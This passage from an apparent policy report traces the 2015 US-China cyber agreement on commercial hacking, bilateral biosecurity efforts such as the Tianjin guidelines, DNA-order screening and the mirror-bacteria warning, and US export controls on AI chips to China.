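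This distinction treated commercial theft as an economic wrong, which China could renounce while continuing to spy on the American government. The United States gave up little, since it already regarded such theft as illegitimate. According to Segal, Chinese officials never seem to have accepted the distinction, and they called American complaints hypocritical, especially after Edward Snowden exposed the extent of American spying. Some close American allies also hack for commercial advantage.

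The distinction also depends on why the hackers stole something, which the victim usually can't tell. *Redline Drawn* (2016), a report by the American security company FireEye, gives the example of navigational technology, which has military and commercial uses. American accusations that Chinese companies copy AI models raise the same difficulty.

### From indictments to an agreement

The US government was slow to complain publicly. According to Segal, officials feared revealing how they detected intrusions, and they wanted China's help with the world economy and with the nuclear programmes of Iran and North Korea. That changed in February 2013, when the security company Mandiant traced attacks on 115 American companies to a unit of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). President Barack Obama raised the matter with Xi that June.

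In May 2014 the Justice Department charged five PLA officers with stealing trade secrets from Westinghouse, U.S. Steel and other companies. It was the first time the United States had charged foreign officials over commercial hacking. China responded by walking out of a cyber dialogue with the United States, according to Nextgov's *US-China Cyber Dialogue to Continue Under Trump* (2016).

On 1 April 2015 Obama signed an order that allowed sanctions on people and companies involved in serious cyber attacks, including any that profited from stolen trade secrets. The order covered threats to US "economic health or financial stability" as well as national security. By September newspapers were reporting that the administration might soon use it against Chinese companies. Obama called the theft "an act of aggression that has to stop", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese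 President Xi's September 2015 State Visit*.

Sanctions would have overshadowed Xi's first state visit to Washington, so Beijing sent Meng Jianzhu, one of the Communist Party's most senior officials, to negotiate. The two presidents announced the agreement on 25 September.

### What the two governments promised

The White House's *President Xi Jinping's State Visit to the United States* (2015) gives the terms:

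- Each side would respond promptly when the other asked for information or help with malicious cyber activity, and would cooperate with investigations as far as its own laws allowed.
- Neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of intellectual property by hacking, where the aim was to give companies a competitive advantage.
- Both would promote international norms for how states behave in cyberspace, and a group of senior experts would discuss them.
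- Ministers would meet twice a year to review how quickly and how well each side answered requests. A hotline would let officials escalate problems with those requests.

At first, the hotline was for following up on unanswered requests, unlike the AI incident channel of 2026, which is for warnings.

The agreement included no inspections or penalties, and because of the word "knowingly", a government could say it had not known what a contractor was doing. But the United States kept its power to impose sanctions. In an interview for *State Dept. 'monitoring China's adherence' to '15 agreement on espionage* (Mitchell, 2018), Christopher Painter, who negotiated the agreement for the State Department, said the United States "didn't give up anything" to get China's promise. China soon made similar promises to Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom.

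### Did the hacking fall?

The best evidence comes from FireEye, which had bought Mandiant. It reviewed activity since early 2013 by 72 groups that it suspected of working from China or for Chinese interests, using its investigations for clients, its monitoring service and data from its security products. FireEye identified 262 compromises, meaning cases in which hackers entered a victim's network from outside. Of these, 182 were in the United States and 80 were elsewhere.

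By Segal's reading of the report, active compromises fell from 60 in February 2013 to fewer than ten in May 2016. FireEye's chief technology officer, Grady Summers, told Nextgov that the company had averaged 35 investigations of Chinese espionage a month for corporate clients in the years before the agreement, and between three and ten a month afterwards.

These figures count all break-ins, whatever their purpose, so they do not measure commercial theft directly. They also cover only break-ins that one company could see, mostly among its own customers. Some hacking of companies continued. In April and May 2016, three of the groups broke into four firms that made semiconductors or the chemicals used in them, although FireEye did not see them take any data.

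The fall also began in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement, which therefore cannot have started it.

### Why it fell

Chinese hackers may have become better at hiding. Segal reports that experts warned of this at the time. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Summers said that Chinese commercial hacking was still high in Europe and had risen in Asia. Hackers who had learned to avoid detection would presumably have avoided it there too, unless they took more care with American targets.

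Another possible explanation for the decline is that Xi was reorganising the armed forces and bringing their scattered hacking units under central control. The Strategic Support Force, the new branch that took over cyber operations, was created only on 31 December 2015, about a year and a half after the decline began, though preparations for it could have had an earlier effect. Xi's anti-corruption campaign, which was under way by January 2013, may also have stopped officers from using state hacking tools for private profit.

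Commercial hacking fell in the United States but stayed high in Europe. American pressure explains this difference well, but neither reform does. FireEye reported an overall decline across the United States and 25 other countries, but more than two-thirds of the compromises were in the United States, so a fall there alone could have produced much of the decline.

The timing also fits American pressure, since the decline began around the time of the May 2014 indictments. FireEye noticed a further drop just before Xi's visit and thought Beijing might have arranged it to avoid bad publicity. It credited a mixture of Xi's reforms, public exposure and American pressure, and saw the agreement as only one point in a longer change. That seems right, and the threat of punishment probably did more to reduce the hacking than the agreement did.

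### The return of the theft

At least one alleged theft took place while FireEye's counts were low. In November 2017 the Justice Department charged three employees of Boyusec, a Chinese security firm, with hacking Siemens, Moody's Analytics and the navigation company Trimble, according to CyberScoop's *DOJ reveals indictment against Chinese cyberspies that stole U.S. business secrets*. The department alleged that they took trade secrets from one victim between December 2015 and March 2016, just after the agreement. The indictment did not accuse the Chinese government, but security researchers believed that Boyusec was a front for the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service.

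In March 2018 the US Trade Representative, the president's chief trade negotiator, found that China was still hacking American companies for their secrets. The Office of the U.S. Trade Representative's *Update Concerning China's Acts, Policies and Practices Related to Technology Transfer* (2018) went further that November and found the theft more frequent and more sophisticated. It drew on several kinds of evidence:

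- The security company CrowdStrike saw Chinese state hacking gain in pace and volume, and FireEye saw dormant groups become active again.
- In a survey by another security company, Carbon Black, 68% of the professionals who respond to cyber attacks named China as the source of attacks they had observed.
- Since March, the Justice Department had charged a dozen people and companies over the theft of secrets from 15 firms.

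Unlike FireEye's count, this evidence does not track hacking consistently over several years. One of the main indictments covered at least five years of hacking, some of it before the agreement. The office also had an interest in the result, because its findings were the legal basis for tariffs.

In July 2018 Painter told Mitchell that the March report did not clearly show a violation, and James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies said most people thought the deal was holding. By October Painter had changed his mind, writing that it was "not surprising that now the relationship has deteriorated, so has the agreement" (Taipei Times, 2018). In November Rob Joyce of the National Security Agency said China was "well beyond the bounds" of the deal (The Washington Times, 2018). The evidence for a relapse was therefore much stronger at the end of 2018 than in the spring.

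Painter's remark suggests that the trade war was to blame, but the surge in hacking must have started before it. Segal considers the explanation possible, because Beijing may have seen little to gain from keeping its promise once the United States was imposing tariffs and blocking Chinese investment. But the first of these tariffs took effect on 6 July 2018, and CrowdStrike's chief technology officer said that year that the surge had already lasted a year and a half. That means it must have begun by the spring of 2017, before the trade investigation opened.

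Segal's other explanation fits these dates better. Beijing may never have meant to stop, and may instead have moved the work from the PLA to more skilled hackers in the Ministry of State Security. The lull would then have lasted only until the ministry had set up its operations. The Boyusec case supports this account. The trade war could still explain why the hacking kept growing, and why neither government did much to save the agreement.

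### What became of the hotline

The two governments took more than a year to set up the hotline. In December 2015 they had not yet decided its scope and procedures (U.S. Department of Justice, *First U.S.-China High-Level Joint Dialogue on Cybercrime and Related Issues*, 2015). In June 2016 they agreed on a work plan and intended to test the line before September (U.S. Department of Justice, *Second U.S.-China Cybercrime and Related Issues High Level Joint Dialogue*, 2016). That December they welcomed its launch and said they would "continue to use" it, which suggests that they had at least tested it (U.S. Department of Justice, *Third U.S.-China High-Level Joint Dialogue on Cybercrime and Related Issues*, 2016).

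The Trump administration kept the arrangement at first. In October 2017, both sides reaffirmed the 2015 promises and agreed to "make full use" of the hotline for urgent matters in significant cyber incidents, a broader purpose than its original one, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *First U.S.-China Law Enforcement and Cybersecurity Dialogue* (2017).

None of these statements mentions a real incident that officials handled over the hotline. The best-documented request for help concerned Boyusec. At the October 2017 meeting, the Justice Department used what it called "the established mechanism" to ask China to investigate the company and stop its hacking. It received "no meaningful response" and published the charges the following month. The department did not say whether it had tried the hotline, although the hotline was meant for problems like an unanswered request.

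The Ministry of State Security was one of the Chinese members of the dialogue set up in 2015, so the Americans may have been asking for help from the ministry that employed the hackers. This may explain why China stayed silent. A government that reports an AI incident could face the same problem if the office that receives the report is also responsible for the system that caused it.

The two sides hoped to meet again in 2018. That July, Lewis said Chinese officials had told him that senior Americans were interested in resuming talks, which implies that the talks had lapsed. In 2022 Segal recommended that the two countries identify contacts for a cyber crisis, which suggests they no longer had a hotline they could rely on. There seems to be no public record of the hotline being used in a real incident, or of when it stopped working.

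### What the economic framing contributed

The agreement led to some joint work. Officials from the two countries held a tabletop exercise in April 2016 and a seminar on protecting networks that August, and they planned to exchange samples of malicious software. The part of the arrangement closest to catastrophic risk came in December 2016, when they said they intended to help each other promptly with incidents that affected critical infrastructure, such as power grids. By October 2017, well before the tariffs, they were only "considering future efforts" on protecting such infrastructure.

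Talks on military matters achieved less during the same rivalry. In 2014 the Pentagon briefed Chinese officers on its doctrine for offensive cyber operations, and the PLA offered nothing in return. The experts' group on norms met once, while the ministerial dialogue on cybercrime met three times in just over a year. The economic framing seems to have enabled some joint work that a military framing would not have. The subject probably explains part of the difference, since police can discuss fraud without revealing how their armed forces would fight.

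US officials had framed China's commercial hacking in economic terms since at least 2013, and they kept that framing through a broken-off dialogue in 2014, an agreement in 2015 and tariffs in 2018. Over that period, the amount China could gain by stopping changed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the theft was worth 5 to China. In 2015, China faced sanctions that would cost it 8, and it could avoid all of them by promising to stop, so the promise was worth making. In 2018, tariffs cost it 20, but hacking was only one of the four practices the United States wanted it to end. If stopping the hacking alone would have reduced that cost by 3, China did better to continue.

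The trade dispute also made it harder for Washington to threaten sanctions again. In 2015 the United States had been willing to risk a summit to stop the theft. In December 2018 the Justice Department charged two more Chinese hackers, and officials said the case was further evidence that China had violated the agreement. The administration had planned to sanction Chinese entities that benefited from the hacking but held off to avoid upsetting the trade talks, according to Miller Politics' *U.S. Charges China Intelligence Officers Over Hacking Companies and Agencies*. Paul Triolo, an analyst at the Eurasia Group, told Politico that Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin and other moderates had held back the harshest measures.

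## Biotechnology as a strategic industry and work on engineered pandemics

In 2021 Chinese and American scientists wrote a code of conduct against the misuse of biology, and the US State Department stayed in close touch with the project. In August 2026 American diplomats in Geneva proposed deleting a reference to that code from a draft report. In between, the United States had begun to treat biotechnology as a strategic industry and the two countries had kept quarrelling over the origin of COVID-19, either of which could explain the change.

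### How biotechnology became an economic-security matter in the United States

The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), which Congress set up to review advances in the field, made the fullest American statement of the case. It is an independent body in the legislative branch, according to Congressional Research Service's *National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology* (2025), so its views are not government policy. One heading in NSCEB's *Charting the Future of Biotechnology* (2025) reads "The United States Must Win the Biotechnology Race". The National Law Review reported that the commission wanted the country to advance faster than China and to slow China down. According to CSIS's *Understanding the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology Report*, the commission urged action within three years and warned that the United States might otherwise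 suffer "a setback from which we may never recover".

That is close to a textbook securitizing move, because it presents the nation as under threat with little time left to act. The measures that followed were mostly ordinary law. On 18 December 2025 Trump signed the BIOSECURE Act as part of the annual defence act. According to Latham & Watkins' *BIOSECURE Act Becomes Law*, federal agencies may not buy equipment or services from a "biotechnology company of concern", and nobody may spend federal grants or loans on them. Agencies also may not hire a contractor that uses such equipment to do the government's work. If the government later lists a company, existing contracts with it have a five-year grace period.

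A 2024 version of the BIOSECURE Act named five companies, including the gene-sequencing firm BGI and the drug manufacturer WuXi AppTec. The final act names none, according to Ropes & Gray's *BIOSECURE Act Enacted* (2026). The White House budget office must instead publish a list of companies by December 2026, drawing partly on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, according to Arnold & Porter's *The BIOSECURE Act Becomes Law in the United States* (2025). Congress thus replaced the public naming of five firms with an administrative process that can cover many more.

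Other American measures cover what researchers and companies send abroad:

- **Equipment.** In January 2025 the Commerce Department put export controls on some advanced machines for sorting cells and identifying proteins, partly because they produce data useful for training AI.
- **Genetic data.** Since April 2025 a Justice Department rule has barred most deals that give China access to the genomes of more than 100 Americans. The same month the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, closed its restricted databases to Chinese institutions.
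- **Grants.** In May 2025 the NIH stopped letting American grant-holders pass money to foreign partners until it had a new system for tracking the funds.
- **Investment.** In October 2026 the Treasury proposed to screen or ban some American investments in Chinese biotechnology. That would put the field beside semiconductors, AI and quantum computing, as Owens and Bettelheim (2026), in *New scrutiny for China biotech deals*, reported.

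Officials gave different reasons for these measures. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, gave a clear economic-security reason when he welcomed the investment proposal as a step towards medicines "researched, developed, and made in America" (House Select Committee on the CCP, *New Biotech Investment Rules Help Stop CCP Takeover of Medicine Supply Chains*, 2026). But when the Department of Homeland Security banned imports from three BGI companies a few days later, it cited forced labour in Xinjiang (House Select Committee on the CCP, *DHS Bans Imports From Three Chinese Genomic Companies*, 2026). The NIH's pause on foreign grants applied to every country. Counting all of these as economic-security measures would exaggerate the effect of the framing. In China the distinction may not matter much. A column published the day after the import ban was titled *Washington weaponizing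 blacklist by targeting biotech*.

Economic interest also limited the restrictions. Western drug companies have put tens of billions of dollars into Chinese biotechnology to fill gaps in their own product lines. *Treasury sweeps biotech into proposed COINS Act restrictions* (Liu, 2026) reports that the Treasury's proposal does not restrict licensing deals, in which an American company buys the rights to a Chinese drug. No comparable industry lobbies for joint work on pandemics.

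### China's rules on genes and exports

China began restricting access to its human genetic resources long before the present rivalry. It issued its first rules in 1998, and a stricter regulation took effect in 2019. Foreign organisations may not collect Chinese samples themselves. They must work with a Chinese partner and obtain approval or register the project. The Biosecurity Law of 2021 asserts state sovereignty over these resources, much as Indonesia did over its flu viruses.

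Chinese rules from 2023 require a security review before anyone gives foreigners genome data on more than 500 people. American rules apply the same idea at a lower threshold of 100 people, so a joint study of patients' genomes may now have to satisfy officials in both countries.

China has fewer export limits in this field. In December 2023 it banned the export of technology for cloning human cells and editing human genes. It has also used its market as leverage. In March 2025, during a tariff dispute, it banned imports of gene sequencers from the American company Illumina, and lifted the ban that November after a trade truce.

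These rules mostly concern human genes, while pandemic research mainly needs pathogens. The American data rule does not even cover pathogen information mixed in with human genetic data. On paper, both governments left some room for work on shared biological dangers.

### The Tianjin guidelines

Scholars at Tianjin University first drafted the model code of conduct for biologists, and China and Pakistan submitted it in 2016 to members of the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty that bans such weapons. From January 2021 the university rewrote the code with the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the InterAcademy Partnership, a network of science academies. They worked "in close liaison" with the US State Department and the Chinese foreign ministry, according to the partnership's *IAP endorses Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines*.

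The result was ten principles for scientists and institutions, which include considering how others could misuse their work, training staff and taking care over what they publish. Nobody has to send a sample or open a laboratory to foreigners. The principles are also voluntary, so governments' support for them is poor evidence that laboratories follow them.

Relations between the two countries were poor during the drafting. About 20 experts discussed the text in online workshops on 8 April and 26 May 2021. On the day of the second workshop, Biden ordered American intelligence agencies to report within 90 days on how COVID-19 had begun, but the scientists still finished the text in July.

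China then promoted the guidelines as a diplomatic achievement, though it shared the credit. Its ambassador sent them to the UN that September and noted that Johns Hopkins had helped develop them after discussions among scientists from 21 countries (United Nations, *Letter dated 23 September 2021 from the Permanent Representative of China*, 2021). Wang reported in the South China Morning Post that a senior Chinese diplomat presented them in Geneva as China sought a bigger role in governing biosecurity.

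Five years later the guidelines came up in talks on strengthening the convention. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a daily record of the August session, reports that the United States proposed deleting the sentence that mentioned them. China replied that earlier drafts had said "endorse" and that it would not accept anything weaker than "acknowledge". Iran suggested "take note".

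This looks like crowding out, since the United States had been close to the project in 2021 and the text had not changed. But the American delegation also resisted proposals that week that had little to do with China. It objected to letting the EU and other outside donors pay into a fund, and it alone held out against compromise wording on how to choose scientific experts. A general dislike of UN commitments would explain the proposal about as well as rivalry in biotechnology does. The guidelines are also named after a Chinese city, so mentioning them in a treaty document gives China some prestige even though it transfers no technology.

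### Screening orders for DNA

Many companies make DNA to order from a sequence the customer sends. In 2017 Canadian researchers reported that they had rebuilt horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from pieces they bought this way. A company can guard against misuse by comparing each order with the sequences of dangerous organisms and checking that the buyer has a good reason to want it. If only one country does this, a customer refused there can try a company in another country.

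Work between the United States and China on screening is unofficial. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association brought experts together in 2024 and again online in January 2025, according to NTI (2025). The experts discussed screening, the oversight of research that could be misused, and the use of AI in biology. In February 2026 the two organisations issued a joint statement, published by NTI, which called for mandatory screening of both orders and customers, under rules that each country would write to suit its own laws.

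The United States had not met this standard itself. A 2024 White House framework required federally funded researchers to use companies that screen, but in May 2025 Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it. GCBR Organization Updates (2026), a newsletter on catastrophic biological risks, reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic were among those who signed an open letter in mid-2026 asking Congress to make screening compulsory.

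Economic security concerns could help countries cooperate on screening DNA orders. Screening takes time and money, and a company that refuses suspicious orders may lose business to one that accepts them. A government that wants to protect its own DNA manufacturers therefore has a reason to want its rival's manufacturers to follow the same rule, much as chipmakers preferred to limit their emissions together. Nothing suggests that this motive has influenced either government so far.

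Agreed rules would not be enough to catch a determined buyer who split an order between an American and a Chinese company. The companies would also have to compare orders or warn each other about customers, which would mean sending commercial and personal information across the border. Lists of dangerous sequences are sensitive too, because a would-be attacker could learn from them what to look for.

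### The warning against mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules of life have a handedness, like a glove. Natural DNA is built from right-handed units and natural proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would be a living cell with the handedness of all these molecules reversed. Immune systems recognise germs largely by molecular shape, so they might not detect such a cell, and neither might the predators that keep natural bacteria in check. Mirror bacteria could kill people, animals and crops, and would probably be impossible to contain, according to *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation* (Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman, 2025).

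Nobody has created mirror life. Cuéllar and colleagues think it would probably take at least 10 years, or less with a determined effort costing $500 million to $1 billion. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) estimates 10 to 30 years.

In December 2024, 38 scientists from nine countries published a warning in *Science*, *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues), along with a 300-page technical report. According to Tianjin University, they recommended that nobody create mirror life unless research conclusively showed it would be safe. The signatories include three scientists based in China: Liu Chenli, Zhang Weiwen and Zhu Xinguang. Zhang belongs to the Tianjin centre that drafted the guidelines, and another signatory, Thomas Inglesby, directs the Johns Hopkins centre that helped revise them. The link between the two centres had therefore survived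 more than three years of worsening US-China relations.

Several of the scientists had once hoped to make mirror cells themselves. By early 2026 the signatories knew of nobody still trying, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. The follow-up has been busy:

- Germany's Central Committee on Biological Safety examined the analysis independently in 2025 and supported its main findings.
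- Scientists, ethicists and officials met in California, Paris and Manchester in 2025, and the American National Academies held a workshop.
- In 2026 WHO and the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers published short explanations of the danger, and the British government promised to work on it internationally.
- The American and Chinese organisations behind the February 2026 statement said that such organisms "should never be created", which is firmer than the conditional wording of 2024.

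Some of this support is less independent than it appears. David Relman, who co-wrote *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation*, and Matthew Nicotra, who helped write the policymaker's guide, both signed the original warning. The German review is better evidence that the science is sound.

The scientists agreed easily because they were giving up little. Cuéllar and colleagues contrast mirror bacteria with nuclear weapons, which existed and gave their owners an advantage before anyone tried to control them. The most plausible use for mirror bacteria is to produce mirror-image molecules for medicines, and chemists can already make those without living cells. To apply Grieco's formula, suppose each country gives up research worth 1 and avoids a catastrophic loss of 10. Both gain 9, so neither has to worry that the other gains more.

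A broader ban would be harder to agree on. Nobody has settled where the forbidden research should begin, and some of the steps towards a mirror cell are useful in their own right. Zhu Ting's laboratory at Westlake University in Hangzhou is among the leaders in building large mirror-image molecules. Suppose banning that work reduced China's gain from the agreement by 4, to 6, and the United States' gain by 1, to 9. China would refuse if it gave the gap between the two gains a weight of more than 2. Cuéllar and colleagues think a ban can leave room for useful work on mirror molecules. They also warn that some scientists may want to protect their own research even if it would help others create mirror bacteria.

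### Talks under the Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors or other formal way to check that members obey it. The last big attempt to add a way to do so ended in 2001, when the United States rejected a draft protocol, partly because inspections might expose companies' confidential information. This was an economic security objection, although the term was not yet popular and China was not the main concern.

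Members of the Biological Weapons Convention started again in 2022 with a working group whose subjects include verification. The group decides by consensus, so any one country can block its decisions. Its December 2025 session ended without a final report. CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025) blames much of the lost time on Iran for repeatedly reopening points on which no other country agreed with it. Russia had also blocked substantive annual meetings of the treaty's members over the role of observers.

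By the second day of the August 2026 session, delegates had agreed on 90.6% of the draft text. The United States raised questions about the words "legally-binding" in the verification section, although Trump had told the UN in September 2025 that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention with the help of AI. Delegates made progress on a body to review new science but remained divided over transfer controls, according to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026). Only one session remained, from 7 to 11 December, before the 2027 review conference.

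Economic security affects the treaty most directly through transfer controls. Exporting countries want to keep the right to refuse sales of biological equipment and materials, while importing countries want a way to challenge refusals. Each new American control on laboratory machines gives China more to complain about. But this dispute is decades old, and Iran and Russia have done the most to hold up the talks, so the talks might have stalled even if the United States and China had framed biotechnology differently.

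China has meanwhile done practical work to support investigations of suspected biological weapons use. The UN Secretary-General can send experts and laboratories to carry out these investigations, and China led tests of the laboratories' skills in 2022 and 2024, according to the Chinese news report *中俄等18国发表联合声明* (闫, 2026). In October 2026 China joined Russia and 16 other states in asking for a review of the investigation rules, which have hardly changed since 1990. A review could update the rules, but it could also give states that dislike the system a chance to weaken it.

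### Was it the quarrel over COVID-19?

The dispute over the origin of COVID-19 is mainly about blame. If the pandemic began with an accident in a Wuhan laboratory, as many American politicians believe, China would bear much of the responsibility for millions of deaths. China therefore has reason to withhold evidence whether or not it treats biotechnology as a strategic industry. In June 2025 a WHO expert group said China had still not supplied hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients that WHO had asked for.

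Some American limits also come from this dispute. In May 2025 Trump stopped federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in China (experiments that can make a pathogen more harmful or contagious) and linked the order to the suspicion about Wuhan. The controls on equipment and investment instead follow the pattern of earlier controls on chips, and would make sense on economic-security grounds even if the pandemic had never happened.

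The dates help separate the two influences. The Tianjin guidelines were developed in 2021, when the quarrel was intense but Washington had not yet passed most of its biotechnology measures, so the quarrel alone was not enough to stop scientists from agreeing on norms or to keep the State Department away. The American objection came after the economic measures. This is consistent with the framing having had an effect, but the administration had also changed, and the new one took a harder line on both the pandemic and the UN.

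In 2018 the NIH began to investigate scientists who might have hidden foreign ties, most of them with China. In a 2024 article in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Ruixue Jia, Margaret Roberts, Ye Wang and Eddie Yang studied the publications of more than 113,000 American life scientists from 2010 to 2021. They compared scientists who had worked with Chinese colleagues with those who had worked with colleagues in other countries. After the investigations began, those with Chinese partners became less productive than the others, especially in fields with more NIH money and more joint work with China.

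The comparison removes anything that affected all international research equally, but COVID-19 did not affect it all equally. China kept its borders closed for longer than most countries, and the quarrel over the pandemic may have made Chinese partners in particular seem risky, so the last two years of data reflect several causes. The article also measures American scientists' output, not how often they published with Chinese colleagues. Still, the investigations, which officials justified as protection for American research, probably did real damage.

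### What has to cross the border

| Work | What the partners must exchange | Who took part | Position by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tianjin guidelines | A text | Universities, in touch with both governments | United States opposes a mention in the treaty report |
| DNA-order screening | Rules, and customer details if companies warn each other | Non-profit organisations | Joint call for mandatory screening |
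| Mirror bacteria | Published analysis | Individual scientists | Meetings continue, limits not settled |
| Origin of COVID-19 | Gene sequences from early patients | WHO experts and Chinese authorities | China has not supplied the sequences |
| Studies of human genomes | Patient data and samples | Hospitals and universities | Both governments restrict exchange |

Work that needs only agreed norms has done better than work that needs data, samples or money, partly because an official can stop a shipment or a grant but cannot easily stop two scientists from reaching the same conclusion. The norms also require less of everyone, since a promise never to build something that nobody can build yet is a much easier test of cooperation than a request for patient records.

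The Tianjin guidelines are the exception, and they differ from the mirror-life warning mainly in who backed them. The warning came from individuals in nine countries, and neither the American nor the Chinese government had to accept the other's text to support it. China's government had proposed the original code and then asked a treaty body to recognise the resulting guidelines. Official American involvement has since faded. The State Department was close to the drafting in 2021, but the later talks on screening were between non-profit organisations. Unofficial groups can maintain contacts when relations are bad, but only governments can make DNA companies screen their orders.

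Scientists still want to share methods and data as well as norms. At a 2026 summit on synthetic cells, researchers from the United States, China and 11 other countries agreed on the importance of common standards and of open platforms for exchanging protocols and sequence data, according to SIAT's *SynCell Global Summit 2026* (2026). Building cells from non-living parts is one possible route to a mirror bacterium, so such a platform could spread techniques that the scientists who warned about mirror bacteria may later want to restrict. Export-control officials would have their own reasons to take an interest in the platform.

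## Controls on AI chips and models between the United States and China

The Commerce Department's export controls on laboratory machines followed the pattern of its earlier controls on computer chips. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted the chips that Chinese companies can buy to train AI models. American officials have given several reasons for these restrictions. China has responded with restrictions on minerals, purchases of American chips and, since October 2026, exports of its own AI technology.

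### Why chips are the point of control

Training an AI model takes data, algorithms and computing power. Data and algorithms are easy to copy, but computing power comes from physical chips that very few companies can make. The largest developers buy these chips by the tens of thousands. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the leading AI chips. TSMC makes them in Taiwan with machines that print extremely fine circuits, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the most advanced of those machines. The United States can therefore affect China's supply of chips by regulating a handful of firms.

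To decide which chips need an export licence, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gives each chip a score:

score = trillions of operations per second × length of each operation in bits

Nvidia's H200 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so it scores about 15,800. Exporters have to apply for a licence for any chip that scores above the threshold. BIS reviews some applications with a "presumption of denial", meaning it normally refuses them, and judges others case by case.

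Companies can design chips to fall just outside a threshold. The October 2022 rule covered chips that scored at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia soon sold the H800 in China, which calculated as fast as its best chip but exchanged data more slowly. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, trained its V3 model on 2,048 of them. In October 2023, BIS dropped the condition about data exchange and added a lower threshold of 2,400 for some chips. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored about 2,370.

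### From military use to bargaining chip

BIS justified the 2022 rule mainly on military grounds. It wanted to make it harder for China to buy or produce advanced chips with military uses, according to Thompson Hine's *BIS issues interim final rule to implement additional export controls* (2022). Officials stressed other reasons as the rules changed:

| Date | Measure | Main reasons officials gave |
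|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for advanced chips and chipmaking equipment | Military use |
| October 2023 | Wider thresholds, which cover the H800 | Military use and gaps in the first rule |
| January 2025 | "Diffusion rule": licences worldwide for chips and some models | Keeping the most advanced AI in American and allied hands |
| April 2025 | Licence needed for the H20 | Possible use in Chinese supercomputers |
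| July 2025 | H20 sales allowed again | Trade talks |
| January 2026 | H200 sales considered case by case | American jobs, revenue and technological superiority |
| November 2026 | Limits on chips that Chinese companies rent abroad | Closing a way around the controls |

The military reason for the controls was probably never the only one. Three weeks before the 2022 rule, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips.

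The Biden administration issued the diffusion rule in its last days. It would have divided countries into three groups, with free access for close allies, limits for most others and a near-ban for China and other countries under an American arms embargo. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, after protests from industry and allies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS formally removed most of the rule in November 2026, including its specific control on the unreleased weights of some powerful models. The United States now controls chips and large-scale rented computing.

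Nvidia's H20 chip is the clearest example of a security control that became something to trade. In April 2025 the US government required a licence for the chip, which stopped sales, and in July it let them resume. Treasury Secretary Bessent called the restriction "a negotiating chip" in trade talks with China, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked its removal to a deal on Chinese rare-earth magnets. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China.

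In December 2025 Trump offered China the much faster H200 in exchange for a 25% fee to the US government, which he said would "support American jobs, strengthen U.S. Manufacturing, and benefit American taxpayers" (JD Supra, *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*). The government collects the fee as an import duty, which Trump proclaimed on 14 January 2026 (Covington, *US Commerce Department revises license review policy for exports*, 2026). TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, but they pass through American customs because an American laboratory has to test samples from each shipment in the United States before the chips go to China.

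Issue linkage predicts this kind of bargaining, but the United States got minerals and money from the H20 and H200 deals, not safety measures. The deals also make it harder for Washington to present later limits as safety measures, because Chinese officials have seen it lift a security restriction in return for payment.

### Why China turned down the H200

Concern about relative gains is explicit in the H200 rule, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). One aim is to keep China's advanced computing capabilities from exceeding American ones. A seller may ship to China at most half as many chips of a given model as it ships to American customers, and it must certify that the exports will not delay American orders. The rule covers only chips that score below 21,000, which excludes Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation.

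Washington approved sales of Nvidia AI chips to ten Chinese companies, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Li (2026) reported in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* that deliveries were still negligible in July 2026. Each company could reportedly buy up to 100,000 H200s, but most of the chips had to stay outside mainland China, according to James (2026) in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. By November, several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each, while around 600,000 sat in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports.

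Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from this generation in the quarter that ended on 25 October. It then stopped shipping them without explaining why. According to AsiaOne, Beijing imposed its restrictions because it wants to depend less on American technology, even though Chinese companies need more computing power.

Grieco's formula provides another possible reason. In the earlier example, the follower always accepted the deal because it gained more than the leader. The H200 rule is designed to give the United States, the leader, the larger gain. If the sales were worth 6 to the United States and 3 to China (invented numbers), and China gave the difference a weight of k, the deal would be worth 3 − 3k to China. China would refuse if k were more than 1. If American officials designed an exchange of AI safety methods to preserve their country's lead, China might refuse that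 too.

### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company can also use an American chip without importing it, for example by renting time on one in a data centre in Malaysia. The rule that BIS filed on 16 November 2026 requires anyone who ships advanced chips to obtain a licence if they know that the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies based in China or another embargoed country. It also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American customers.

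"Significant" means more than 12 million on the BIS scale, added up across a data centre or a group of linked ones. That is about 760 H200s:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760

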